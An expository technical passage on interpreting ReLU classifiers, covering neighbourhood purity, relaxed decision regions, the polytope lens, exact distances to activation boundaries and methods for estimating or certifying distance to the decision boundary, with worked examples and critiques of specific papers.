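Caicedo and colleagues warn that neighbourhood purity can make a wrong prediction look well supported. In one of their examples, the network classified a picket fence as a space heater with 90% confidence. The four nearest training images by contribution were all space heaters, whose grids resemble the slats of a fence, so neighbourhood purity was 1, the highest possible value. The four nearest by raw activations included two picket fences, which would have alerted a user to the problem.

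Neighbours chosen by raw activations can also be misleading. For a correctly classified Arabian camel, the four nearest images by contribution were all camels, while the nearest by raw activations included African elephants in similar outdoor settings. Caicedo and colleagues therefore recommend checking both kinds of neighbour. Agreement between the two can also help explain an apparent error. The network classified one image labelled "rugby ball" as a seashore, and its neighbours of both kinds were mostly beach scenes, which suggests that the label was wrong and the prediction was reasonable.

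They also propose using low neighbourhood purity to flag likely errors, but the picket fence example shows that this check would miss some confident errors.

### Relaxed decision regions

Inputs can also be grouped by activation pattern, provided that the patterns don't have to match exactly. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, compare patterns by their Hamming distance. One example uses VGG19, a large image network, and a photograph of a stage. The four training images with the closest patterns differed from it on 2,741 to 2,837 units. Yet three were labelled "stage", the fourth was labelled "oboe", and all four showed people in a stage-like place. By contrast, the nearest images by straight-line distance between activations included a spider web and a dishrag.

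To turn such neighbours into a region, Chang and colleagues look for a small set of units that the neighbours have in common:

1. Choose a target sample and the layer or layers whose units to compare.
2. Find the k samples with the closest patterns, including the target itself.
3. Keep only the units that are in the same state for all k samples.
4. From these, select the t units whose states differ most in frequency between the k samples and the rest of the data.
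5. Put every sample that matches the target on those t units into the group.

Suppose three units remain after the third step. Unit 1 is on for all k samples and for 90% of the other samples, a difference of 10 percentage points. Unit 2 is off for all k samples and on for 70% of the others, a difference of 70 points. Unit 3 is on for all k samples and for 20% of the others, a difference of 80 points. With t = 2, the method selects units 2 and 3, and the group contains every sample with unit 2 off and unit 3 on. If the two units were independent among the other samples, the group would contain the original k samples and about 30% × 20% = 6% of the others.

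Chang and colleagues call the result a relaxed decision region. The name is confusing because they use "decision region" to mean a linear region and "decision boundary" to mean the activation boundary. A relaxed decision region is a union of many linear regions, and the inputs inside it can have different predicted classes.

A larger t narrows the group by adding conditions, while a larger k usually broadens it because the selected units have to be consistent across more samples. Chang and colleagues found that k from 5 to 10 and t from 9 to 15 worked well in the second-to-last block of convolutional layers. In VGG19, groups from early layers tended to share shapes and spatial layout, while groups from later layers shared details specific to a class, so purity with respect to class labels depends partly on the layer.

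Chang and colleagues measured purity by training three networks to tell cats from dogs, forming groups around 50 random target images, and computing the share of each group that belonged to the target's breed. All methods produced groups of the same size, so none gained an advantage from having smaller groups.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed decision region | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
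| Nearest activation patterns | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Nearest activations by angle | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.283 |
| Nearest activations by straight-line distance | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |

The Oxford Pets dataset has 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds, so a random group from the correct species would be about 5% pure. The patterns clearly contain information about breed, although the training task didn't require it. This would be less surprising if the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, as image networks often do, because ImageNet has labels for many dog breeds.

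The choice of distance affects purity at least as much as the relaxation does. In ResNet50, switching from straight-line distance to activation patterns raises purity by 16 points, and selecting a few units adds another 8. In MobileNetV2, selecting units adds less than two points, which could easily be chance with 50 targets. Even at the highest purity, 0.408, most members of a typical group belong to another breed. The groups may reflect something broader than breed, such as coat or pose, which this test would count as impurity.

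Chang and colleagues also use the method to investigate errors. When VGG19 classified a French bulldog as a saluki, they compared the image's group with images of French bulldogs rather than with the rest of the data. The units that stood out responded to long legs, which are typical of salukis. This comparison shows what the misclassified image had in common with its group, but not that changing the legs would have corrected the prediction.

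### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) give a theoretical reason for grouping similar patterns. Two adjacent linear regions, which they call polytopes, typically differ in the state of a single unit. Unless that unit has unusually large weights, the two regions have similar affine formulas. A network can therefore process two inputs similarly by placing them in nearby regions, and a group of nearby regions may correspond to one meaning. They divide the space of a hidden layer's outputs into regions, rather than the input space, and their patterns cover the units in one or more of the layers that follow.

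The experiments tested the idea on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT2-small, a language model. They used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds densely packed groups of samples. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it leaves scattered samples out. The experiments clustered raw activations for both models, and for GPT2-small they also clustered activation patterns, using Hamming distance.

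Most clusters appeared to have a single meaning. In InceptionV1, some contained one type of animal. In GPT2-small, where each sample is a token (a word or part of a word) in its context, an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and a later one grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. Other clusters contained decimal points, references to figures and tables, or spans of time. On/off patterns were enough to produce these clusters, even though they don't record how strongly each unit responds. Black and colleagues point out that a pattern imposes many inequalities on the activations, which confine them to a small region and so preserve much of that information.

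### Measuring purity in a language model

These clusters have no purity scores. Black and colleagues read examples from each one and decided what they had in common, which is a less reliable test. They describe one cluster as words followed by commas, then add "or conjunctive pronouns?" At least three examples from another cluster come from the same passage of dialogue, so their similarity may reflect a shared source rather than a shared meaning. The share of tokens assigned to a cluster also matters, because HDBSCAN leaves samples out and even very coherent clusters could cover only a small part of the text.

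A purity score would require a class for each token. The class could be the next token, since a language model is a classifier that chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary, but it could also be the current token, its part of speech or the topic of the text. This choice can change the score a lot. A cluster of decimal points is 100% pure if the class is the current token, but only about 10% pure if the class is the next token and all ten digits are equally likely to follow. A purity score for a language model therefore means little unless the researchers state which classes they used.

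The experiments date from 2022 and used GPT2-small, which is tiny by current standards. They show that some clusters in a language model are easy to interpret, but they don't establish how pure the clusters in a modern model would be.

### Are boundaries denser between classes?

Black and colleagues did measure one link between activation patterns and class labels. If linear regions reflect meaning, they reasoned, there should be more activation boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. A raw count would be misleading, because images of different classes also tend to lie further apart. They therefore used a density:

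- boundary density = (number of units on which two patterns differ) / (straight-line distance between the two activation vectors)

For example, suppose two images of the same class differ on 200 units at a distance of 10, and two images of different classes differ on 440 units at a distance of 20. Dividing by distance gives densities of 20 and 22. This removes most of the difference between 200 and 440, and the test checks for the difference that remains.

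In InceptionV1, density was lower for pairs of images from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it was larger in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues explain that early layers respond to lines and curves, which can differ greatly between two photographs of dogs, while later layers respond to features such as fur and faces.

One objection to the polytope lens is that every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights, so the existence of regions is not evidence that they are meaningful. Black and colleagues address this by repeating the density test on an untrained network, where pairs from the same class did not have lower density. Training thus changes how boundaries relate to classes, which fits the finding by He and colleagues that patterns of same-class images are close together only after training.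 The control does not show that regions are the best units for explaining a network.

In another experiment, Black and colleagues multiplied the activations of a hidden layer by different factors and tracked the predicted class. They expected the class to change where activation boundaries were dense. The boundaries were densest when they scaled the activations down to about half their original size, but the predicted class also changed when they scaled the activations up, where there were few boundaries. Dense activation boundaries are therefore not a reliable sign that the decision boundary is near.

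### Regions or directions

The main alternative to the polytope lens is the view that networks represent features as directions, which are weighted combinations of units. A feature could then keep its meaning across many linear regions. Black and colleagues found some support for this view themselves when they extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT2-small. Most of the directions they examined had a single meaning, even when they ignored the regions.

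Critics add that clustering whole activation vectors can't distinguish the two views, because under both a network would map similar inputs to nearby points. A more informative experiment would show that each meaning of a direction with several unrelated meanings occupies a separate range of values along it.

Most language models use layer normalisation, which raises a further difficulty. It rescales a vector to a roughly fixed length before the next layer, which preserves the vector's direction but can move it into another linear region, so regions would be a fragile way to store meaning. Defenders of the polytope lens reply that if every boundary passes through the origin, rescaling never moves a vector across one. Each region is then a range of directions, and the region-based and direction-based views largely agree.

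Clusters also have the practical limitation that each sample belongs to at most one, although a photograph can show both a duck and a sunny day. A cluster of sunny duck photographs would be pure for that combination without showing how the network represents ducks or sunny days separately. Black and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they are unsure whether the benefits of working with regions justify the added complexity.

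### Smooth activation functions

Linear regions exist only if the activation function consists of straight pieces, as ReLU does. GPT2-small uses GELU, which is smooth. GELU multiplies a unit's pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. In the derivation for ReLU networks, each entry of a mask was 0 or 1. With GELU, the entry is Φ(z), which can take any value in between:

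| Pre-activation z | ReLU mask entry | GELU mask entry |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.999 |

The masks still reproduce the network's output exactly, but they now change whenever the input changes the pre-activations, so two different inputs hardly ever share a formula. In the small three-unit network, the scores at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) are both −1 with ReLU, but −1.17 and −1.12 with GELU. The flat region has disappeared, and every small movement of the input changes the score.

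Researchers can still record whether each pre-activation is above or below zero and group samples by the resulting on/off patterns. But the samples in a group no longer share an exact formula, so treating them as if they did is an approximation, which is worst for units whose pre-activations are close to zero. Black and colleagues describe an extension that replaces the on/off pattern with the probability that an input belongs to each region, then averages the regions' formulas, weighted by those probabilities. Neighbourhood purity avoids the problem because it needs only a distance between samples. NObSP requires the last layer to be linear but does not restrict the activation functions before it.

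### Entropy in place of purity

The purity of a group with respect to one class doesn't depend on how the other samples are divided among classes. If four of a group's eight samples are camels, its purity with respect to camels is 50% whether the other four are all elephants or one each from four other classes. Entropy distinguishes these cases. It is the sum of −P × log P over all classes in the group, where P is the share of the group that belongs to a class. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. It is zero if all the samples belong to one class.

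Entropy does not depend on which class is most common. A group of eight elephants has zero entropy even if the target is a camel, but its purity with respect to camels is zero, which shows the mismatch. The two measures can therefore rank methods differently. In MobileNetV2, Chang and colleagues found that relaxed decision regions had a larger share of members from the target's breed than the nearest activation patterns did (purity 0.346 against 0.329), but were also slightly more mixed overall (entropy 1.531 against 1.498).

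The zoNNscan index measures entropy around an input without using neighbouring samples or labels. It draws random points from a ball around the input, runs the network on each, and averages the entropy of the output probabilities. A high value means the network's class predictions in that zone are uncertain. The result depends on the radius of the ball, much as neighbourhood purity depends on K.

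Entropy also depends on how confident the network's probabilities are. At the point (1, 1), the small network's score of 1 gives class A a probability of 73%, with an entropy of 0.58. Multiplying all the network's scores by 10 leaves every prediction and the decision boundary unchanged, but reduces the entropy at that point to less than 0.001. Low entropy can therefore mean that the network is overconfident rather than that the boundary is far away.

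Random sampling can also miss a nearby boundary when the input has many dimensions. If a flat decision boundary lies one-fifth of the radius from the centre of a ball around a 784-pixel MNIST image, only about one in 100 million random points in the ball falls beyond it, because a random direction has almost no component towards the boundary. A sample of a few thousand points would almost certainly contain only one predicted class, even though a small change in the right direction would alter the prediction.

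## Distance to the nearest activation boundary

Random sampling can miss a boundary close to an input. In a ReLU network, a short formula gives the exact distance to the nearest activation boundary, so sampling is unnecessary for these boundaries. If an input changes by less than this distance, it stays in its linear region, and the affine formula A x + D gives the network's exact scores. A lender could use the affine formula to calculate an applicant's score at a slightly higher income without running the network again.

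The distance to the nearest activation boundary does not show how far an input can move before its predicted class changes. In the three-unit network from the first section, the input (1, 1) is 0.71 from the nearest activation boundary, but a move of 0.35 is enough to change its class. The input (0.4, 0.4) is only 0.14 from the nearest activation boundary, but changing its class takes a move of 0.49.

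### The formula

A hidden unit switches on or off where its pre-activation z reaches zero. How far away that is depends on the size of z and on how fast z changes as the input moves. The gradient of z with respect to the input, written g here, lists the slope of z along each input feature. Its length, ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then:

- distance to one unit's boundary = |z| / ‖g‖
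- activation-boundary distance = the smallest of these values over all hidden units

For a unit in the first layer, g is just the unit's own weights. For a unit in a later layer, g also depends on the layers before it. In the notation of the first section, the gradients of the second-layer units are the rows of W2 M1 W1. At (1, 1), the three units of the example give:

| Unit | z | Gradient g | ‖g‖ | Distance |
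|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| a2 | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.71 |

Unit b has the nearest boundary, the line x1 + x2 = 1, and the closest point on it is (0.5, 0.5).

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) proved this formula in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* as part of a method for making classifiers harder to fool. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) studied the same distance in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* because gradient-based explanations can change sharply between similar inputs. The gradient is certain to stay the same only while the activation pattern does.

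### Why the distance is exact

The proof takes four steps:

1. Inside the linear region that contains the input x, every pre-activation is an affine function of the input. A change d to the input therefore changes z by exactly g·d, the sum of the products of their entries.
2. The size of g·d is at most ‖g‖ × ‖d‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). To bring z to zero, d must be at least |z| / ‖g‖ long, and a step of that length along g, or directly against it, is enough.
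3. Move x in a straight line in any direction. Until some unit switches, all the affine formulas still hold, so the first unit to switch does so where its own formula reaches zero. By step 2, this takes a move at least as long as the smallest |z| / ‖g‖.
4. Now move x by exactly that length towards the closest unit's boundary. No other unit can switch earlier, because the other boundaries are at least as far away. The move ends on the edge of the region, so the smallest value is the exact distance and not just a lower limit.

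The argument works because the region is a convex polytope, whose edge is made up only of pieces of the units' flat boundaries. Outside the region, the boundaries of later units need not be flat. Hanin and Rolnick describe them as "bent hyperplanes", which can bend only where they meet the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. In the example, b's boundary follows x1 + x2 = 1 where both inputs are positive, then bends to follow x2 = 1 where x1 is negative. This bend can't affect the distance from (1, 1), because an input has to leave the region to get past it.

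Croce and colleagues also cover other ways to measure the size of a change. Only the norm of the gradient is different:

| Size of a change | Divide \|z\| by | Distance at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line length | square root of the sum of squared slopes | 0.71 |
| Largest change to any one input | sum of the absolute slopes | 0.50 |
| Sum of the absolute changes to all inputs | largest absolute slope | 1.00 |

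So the formula for (1, 1) holds if each input changes by less than 0.5 in either direction. A feature can often change by more than this if it changes alone. Lowering x1 alone leaves the region only after a decrease of 1.0, and raising it never does. The activation-boundary distance is measured in the direction where the boundary is closest, which may not be a change anyone would ask about.

### What changes at the boundary

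A ReLU network's scores are continuous across an activation boundary, so the old formula is still nearly right just beyond it, and the error grows in proportion to the distance past the boundary. At (0.45, 0.45), which is 0.07 beyond b's boundary, the formula from (1, 1) gives a score of −1.2, while the true score is −1, an error of 0.2. The error grows faster the more the unit affects the output. If b's output counted for a hundredth as much, the error would be 0.002. A short distance to the boundary therefore means that the formula soon stops being exact, but it may remain a good approximation much farther out.

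Crossing an activation boundary sometimes leaves the output formula unchanged. At (0.2, 0.2), the closest boundaries belong to a1 and a2, each 0.2 away. But b is off there and passes nothing on, so the score is −1 on both sides of each boundary. The formula changes only where b switches on, 0.42 away. If regions were defined by the function rather than by activation patterns, the regions on the two sides would count as one. Hanin and Rolnick point out that such merged regions need not be convex, although the two definitions give similar numbers of regions for most weight settings. To exclude boundaries that don't affect the output, Patel and Montúfar count a unit in their measure of boundary density only if a path of active units connects it to the output. Applying the same filter to the distance formula gives 0.42 in this example. In general, the filtered value is only an estimate, because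 the boundaries of later units can bend once an ignored unit switches.

The guarantee also covers only scores, not probabilities. At (1, 1), the probability of class A rises by about 0.39 per unit of x1. At (1.4, 1.4), in the same linear region and within the 0.71 limit, it rises by only 0.13 per unit because the probability is already close to 1. Re3 reports contributions to both the score and the probability, but the probability contributions hold only at the input for which Re3 computed them. To get the probability at a nearby input, a user has to calculate the new score with the affine formula and then convert it to a probability.

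### The formula in the Re3 paper

Barua and colleagues also define the distance as a minimum of |z| divided by a norm, but they print the norm of the unit's own weights. They use the same symbol earlier in the paper for the weights that multiply the previous layer's outputs. For first-layer units, the previous layer is the input, so the two formulas agree. For units in later layers, the printed formula measures how far the previous layer's activations, not the input, would have to move.

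In the example, unit b has weights (1, 1), whose norm is 1.41, so the printed formula gives a distance of 2 / 1.41 = 1.41 to its boundary. But the first layer doubles every movement of the input, so an input move of 0.71 is enough to reach that boundary. Because the formula overstates b's distance, the smallest of the three values is 1.0, from a1 and a2. Moving both inputs down to 0.45, a distance of 0.78, would therefore appear to stay inside the region but would actually leave it.

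The printed formula can also underestimate the distance. If the first-layer weights are 0.5 instead of 2, b's bias is −0.5 instead of −2, and the output multiplies b by 4, the network has the same regions as the original and gives the same score for every input. The true distance at (1, 1) is still 0.71, but the formula now gives 0.35 instead of 1.0. For later layers, the printed quantity depends on how the network divides its scaling between layers, so it does not reliably measure the size of the network's regions.

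The published equation may not match what the Re3 code computes. If the code divides by the full gradient, the reported distances are correct and only the equation is wrong. The correct version would take almost no extra computation, since Re3 already multiplies the masked weight matrices together to get A, and the partial products contain the required gradients. The distances can also be checked directly by moving each sample slightly less than its reported distance towards each unit's boundary and seeing whether the activation pattern stays the same.

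The paper calls the activation boundary a "decision boundary", which adds to the confusion. Gaines and Bi instead call it a "neuron boundary" in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, and Lee and colleagues explicitly distinguish linear regions from the decision regions that classes define.

### Validity curves

To summarise the distances for a whole dataset, Barua and colleagues draw a validity curve. For each step size s, it shows the share of test samples whose distance exceeds s, and which therefore stay in their region whatever the direction of the step. They also report three thresholds, the step sizes that 90%, 75% and 50% of samples can withstand. For Iris, the results are:

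| | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of samples safe to | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| 75% of samples safe to | 0.087 | 0.046 |
| 50% of samples safe to (median) | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| Largest distance | 1.009 | 0.726 |
| Share of samples safe at a step of 0.5 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

Barua and colleagues standardised the inputs, so a distance of 0.145 is 0.145 standard deviations if only one feature changes. The Iris data record lengths to the nearest millimetre, and one millimetre of sepal length is about 0.12 standard deviations. With three hidden layers, the guaranteed range for half the flowers is smaller than the smallest recorded difference in sepal length.

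Between the two networks, the shortest distances shrank most in relative terms. The 90% threshold fell by more than 60%, and the median fell by 25%. The paper nevertheless concludes that deeper networks mainly lose stability under moderate and large changes, because the validity curves converge at small step sizes. Curves for any two networks converge there, since all of them start at 100% for a step of zero. The paper also cites a drop to 73.3% at the 75% threshold as a sign of fragility, but about 75% of samples remain at that threshold in any network by definition, so only the step size at which this happens is informative about the network.

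The figures are also imprecise because the test set has only 30 flowers. The 90% threshold depends on the three or four flowers closest to a boundary. At a step of 0.5, the share of 23.3% is seven flowers and the share of 6.7% is two. The network with one hidden layer has 26.7%, or eight flowers, so adding the second layer changed the count by one flower.

The printed formula is right for the network with a single hidden layer, so the uncertainty about it affects only the two networks in the table. If the code follows the printed equation, the values are wrong for 4 of the 12 hidden units in the two-layer network and 12 of the 28 in the three-layer network, except where the two norms are equal. When a sample's reported distance comes from a first-layer unit, the true distance could then be the same or shorter, but not longer. When it comes from a later unit, the true distance could be shorter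 or longer. The thresholds of 0.032 and 0.012 might therefore not be safe, and the comparison between depths would mix one correct measurement with two doubtful ones. The validity curve wouldn't reveal this error, because Barua and colleagues calculate it from the distances and not by moving the samples.

### How the distance shrinks as networks grow

Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that the average amount of activation boundary in the input space grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. Inputs therefore lie closer to a boundary in networks with more hidden units.

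If a unit's pre-activation z has a gradient of length G at an input, the distance formula puts the unit's boundary within a small distance ε of the input when |z| is less than εG. This happens with probability 2εGp, where p is the probability density of z near zero. With N such units, the chance that at least one boundary lies within ε is at most 2εGpN. The median distance to the nearest boundary is therefore at least 1 / (4GpN), the value of ε at which this bound reaches one half. Doubling the number of units halves this lower limit if G and p stay the same.

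As a network gains units, the distance each explanation extends shrinks much more slowly than the number of regions can grow. Once there are at least as many units as inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound on the average number of regions grows like the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. For Iris, which has four inputs, doubling the units multiplies that bound by 16 but only halves the limit on the distance.

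Barua and colleagues attribute the shorter Iris distances to depth, but as with the region counts, network size could also explain them. If distance were inversely proportional to the number of units, going from 12 units to 28 would lower the median from 0.145 to about 0.062, but it fell only to 0.109. The proportional rule is rough, since training can change G and p, but the added units are more than enough to explain the drop without a separate effect of depth.

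Patel and Montúfar use the same quantities to measure boundary density around the data. Each unit contributes the length of its gradient multiplied by the probability density of its randomised bias at the value that would put the boundary exactly at the input. A network can therefore have many units and still have inputs far from any boundary, if the pre-activations change slowly or stay far from zero.

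### Enlarging the distance in training

Ordinary training does not reliably move activation boundaries away from the data. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* reports that the distance to the nearest boundary stayed roughly constant while a network learned to classify MNIST digits. If the distance is about the same before and after training, it depends more on the network's size and initial weights than on what the network has learned. Very long training may be different, because Humayun and colleagues observed a late drop in the number of regions near the data. Patel and Montúfar offer a partial explanation by proving that networks whose hidden layers compress the data into few dimensions have a lower density of boundaries, and that the ranks of the weight matrices also limit this density.

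Standard regularisation, which penalises large weights or activations, isn't a dependable remedy either. Barua and colleagues found that it reduced the number of regions in some of their deeper networks and increased it in others. They suggest that future work develop a penalty that directly targets activation patterns.

A closely related penalty already existed. Croce and colleagues add a term to the training loss for every training sample that lies too close to an activation boundary:

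- penalty = max(0, 1 − distance / γ)

Here γ is the distance the designer wants. With γ = 1, the input (1, 1) in the example has a penalty of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, and a sample more than 1 away from every boundary has none. A similar term pushes samples away from the decision boundary, on the correct side of it. Because the smallest distance involves only one unit, Croce and colleagues average the penalty over several of the closest boundaries, so each update moves more of them. They gradually reduce the number of boundaries averaged during training until only the closest ones count.

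They illustrate the effect with two pairs of one-hidden-layer networks. One pair has 100 units and classifies 128 points in the plane, and the other has 1,024 units and classifies MNIST digits. In both pairs, the regions around the training points are visibly larger with the penalty. Lee and colleagues replace the distance with a smoother quantity that is easier to optimise, and develop algorithms that make the calculation practical for larger networks.

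A longer distance isn't always an improvement. If a designer pushed every activation boundary beyond the data, each explanation would hold for the whole dataset, but the network would be just a linear classifier. On data such as the concentric circles that Sudjianto and colleagues used, it would do little better than guessing. The penalty also applies only to training samples, so anyone relying on the longer distances has to measure them again on new data.

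## Distance to the decision boundary

An input can cross many activation boundaries and keep its predicted class. The decision-boundary distance measures how far it can move before the class changes:

- decision-boundary distance = the length ‖d‖ of the smallest change d for which another class's score at x + d reaches the score of the class predicted at x

The distance to the nearest activation boundary has a short exact formula because the linear region around an input is convex and flat-sided. A decision region can span thousands of linear regions, and its boundary can bend wherever it crosses from one to another. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that computing the exact distance to the decision boundary is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every exact method becomes impractically slow on some networks, so researchers mostly work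 with estimates and bounds.

### Why the score gap is not a distance

The score gap is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class. In a network with a single score, it is the absolute value of that score. The gap measures how much the score, rather than the input, has to change to reach the decision boundary, so a large gap suggests that the boundary is far away but doesn't guarantee it. In the three-unit network, the inputs (0.4, 0.4) and (−5, −5) both have a score of −1, but the first is 0.49 from the boundary and the second is 6.5.

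Like entropy, the gap depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the boundary. Gaps from different networks are therefore not comparable.

The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose class A leads class B by 1 and class C by 3. If the lead over B can shrink by at most 1 per unit of movement, and the lead over C by at most 6, the boundary with C is half a unit away and the boundary with B is one unit away.

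### The linear estimate

Dividing the gap by the fastest rate at which it can close gives a length. That rate is the norm of the gap's gradient:

- linear estimate = score gap / ‖gradient of the score gap‖

With more than two classes, one computes the distance for each class other than the predicted one and keeps the smallest. Rescaling the scores does not affect the distance, because it changes the gap and the gradient by the same factor.

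At (1, 1), the score is 1 and the gradient is (2, 2), whose norm is 2.83. The estimated distance to the decision boundary is 1 / 2.83 = 0.35. This estimate is exact because the nearest activation boundary is 0.71 away and the score is affine within that distance. The nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.75, 0.75).

At (2, 0.1), the score is 1.2 and the gradient is again (2, 2), so the estimate is 1.2 / 2.83 = 0.42. But the activation boundary x2 = 0 is 0.1 away, and beyond it, lowering x2 no longer lowers the score. Moving 0.42 against the gradient leads to (1.7, −0.2), where the score is 0.4 and the class is still A. The true distance is 0.51, to the corner of the decision boundary at (1.5, 0).

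The estimate is exact whenever it does not exceed the activation-boundary distance. Otherwise it can be too large or too small, and we know only that the decision boundary is at least as far away as the nearest activation boundary. At (0.4, 0.4), for example, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is infinite. Large networks rarely meet the condition for exactness because they have so many units that some activation boundary is usually very close.

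*Neural Expansion* (2026) describes the linear estimate's error precisely for movement in one chosen direction. It adds a remainder to the starting gap, then divides the sum by the rate at which the gap closes in that direction. The remainder is the true gap at the boundary minus the gap the linear formula gives there. For example, lowering both inputs equally from (2, 0.1) reaches the boundary at (1.5, −0.4), 0.71 away. The linear formula gives a gap of −0.8 there instead of 0, so the remainder is 0.8 and the distance is (1.2 + 0.8) / 2.83 = 0.71. The remainder explains why the estimate was wrong, but calculating it requires locating the boundary.

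### Upper bounds from search

Any input with a different predicted class gives an upper bound, since the nearest boundary can't be farther away than that input. Researchers who study adversarial examples, small changes that make a network misclassify an input, have developed many ways to search for close ones. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, repeats the linear estimate:

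1. Compute the linear estimate for every other class at the current point.
2. Move to where the closest of these estimated boundaries should be.
3. If the class has not changed, repeat from the new point.
4. Take the length of the total change as the distance.

From (2, 0.1), the first step leads to (1.7, −0.2). Only x1 affects the score there, so the second step lowers x1 by another 0.2 and reaches the boundary at (1.5, −0.2). The total change has length 0.58, which is more than the true distance of 0.51 because the first step lowered x2 more than necessary.

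A simpler search needs only a second input with a different class. Repeatedly halving the line segment between them converges on a point where the class changes. On the segment from (2, 0.1) to (1, 0), which belongs to class B, this point is 0.55 away from (2, 0.1).

If only the predicted labels are available, one can sample points around the input and use the distance to the closest one with a different label as an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) does this to train copies of a model whose inner workings are hidden, and refines the result over several rounds of sampling. With many input features, however, random points seldom land on the other side of a nearby boundary, so the bound can be much larger than the true distance.

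*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the decision boundary exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It cuts the slice into regions along the boundaries of the first layer's units, cuts each region along those of the second layer, and continues to the output. Computing 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image network with 138 million weights, took about seven minutes. The distance to the closest boundary point on the slice is only an upper bound on the true distance, since a closer point may lie outside the slice. The method also produces inputs that lie exactly on the boundary. For a network trained on digits, some inputs on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place.

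A failed search for the boundary doesn't establish how far away it is. Gradient-based methods can't determine which direction to search from (0.4, 0.4), although the boundary is only 0.49 away. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, encountered this problem in networks that they trained well beyond the point of lowest test loss. Many gradients away from the boundary were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

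### Guaranteed lower bounds

Certified methods prove that no change shorter than a certain length alters the class. One approach bounds how fast the score can change anywhere. The weights of the example's three layers can stretch a change by factors of at most 2, 1.41 and 1, so the score can change by at most 2.83 per unit of movement. At (2, 0.1), the distance is at least 1.2 / 2.83 = 0.42, which equals the linear estimate because the score changes at this maximum rate there. At (0.4, 0.4), where the linear estimate fails, the same method gives a lower bound of 0.35. In deep networks, the product of the factors is often far greater than any slope the network actually has, so the lower bound on the distance is very small.

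Interval arithmetic instead tracks the range of every unit. Suppose each input can change by up to 0.4 from (2, 0.1):

- x1 lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and x2 between −0.3 and 0.5
- a1 lies between 3.2 and 4.8, and a2 between 0 and 1
- b lies between 1.2 and 3.8, and the score between 0.2 and 2.8

The score stays positive, so the class stays A. The same calculation works for any change of less than 0.5 per input, so 0.5 is also a lower bound on the straight-line distance. Interval arithmetic is so accurate here because raising either input never lowers the score. In most networks, it combines worst cases that can't occur together, and the ranges it computes widen with every layer. Lim and colleagues note that the radius a certified method can prove may be much smaller than the true distance.

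### Exact solvers for small networks

The decision boundary is flat inside each linear region, so finding the closest boundary point within one region is an ordinary convex optimisation problem. An algorithm called GeoCert uses this to search the regions in order of distance:

1. Find the closest decision-boundary point in the region that contains the input, if there is one.
2. Compute the distance to each neighbouring region.
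3. Move on to the closest unexplored region and repeat.
4. Stop when the next region is farther away than the closest decision-boundary point so far.

From (2, 0.1), the closest boundary point in the first region is the corner (1.5, 0), at a distance of 0.51. The region below x2 = 0 is 0.1 away, but its closest boundary point is the same corner. All other regions are at least 1.0 away, so the search ends and 0.51 is the exact distance.

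Lim and colleagues developed a faster version, LayerCert, which divides the space first by the units of the first layer and then by those of later layers. It can discard a whole group of regions if interval arithmetic rules out a decision boundary there. They tested it on 12 networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. The search stopped early once it had proved that every pixel could change by 0.3 of its full range without changing the prediction.

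The best version of LayerCert took between 0.6 and 128 seconds per digit on average, depending on the network. For the slowest network, GeoCert averaged 410 seconds, and both methods exceeded the half-hour limit on at least one digit. Larger networks did not always take longer. A network with four layers of 30 units took under a second, while one with three layers of 20 took 23 seconds.

For the point (2, 0.1), the different methods give:

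| Method | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-boundary distance | 0.10 | Lower bound |
| Limit on the slope | 0.42 | Lower bound |
| Linear estimate | 0.42 | Neither bound in general |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.50 | Lower bound |
| Region-by-region search | 0.51 | Exact distance |
| Halving the line to (1, 0) | 0.55 | Upper bound |
| DeepFool | 0.58 | Upper bound |

### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

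Exact solvers are far too slow for networks that classify photographs. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used search instead, so all their distances are upper bounds. They wanted to know in how many directions the boundary is close, as well as how close it is. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

1. Find the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, while keeping every pixel within its valid range.
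2. Find the smallest such change that is perpendicular to all the previous ones, and repeat until there are 50.
3. Draw 100 random combinations of these directions, and locate the boundary along each by repeated halving.

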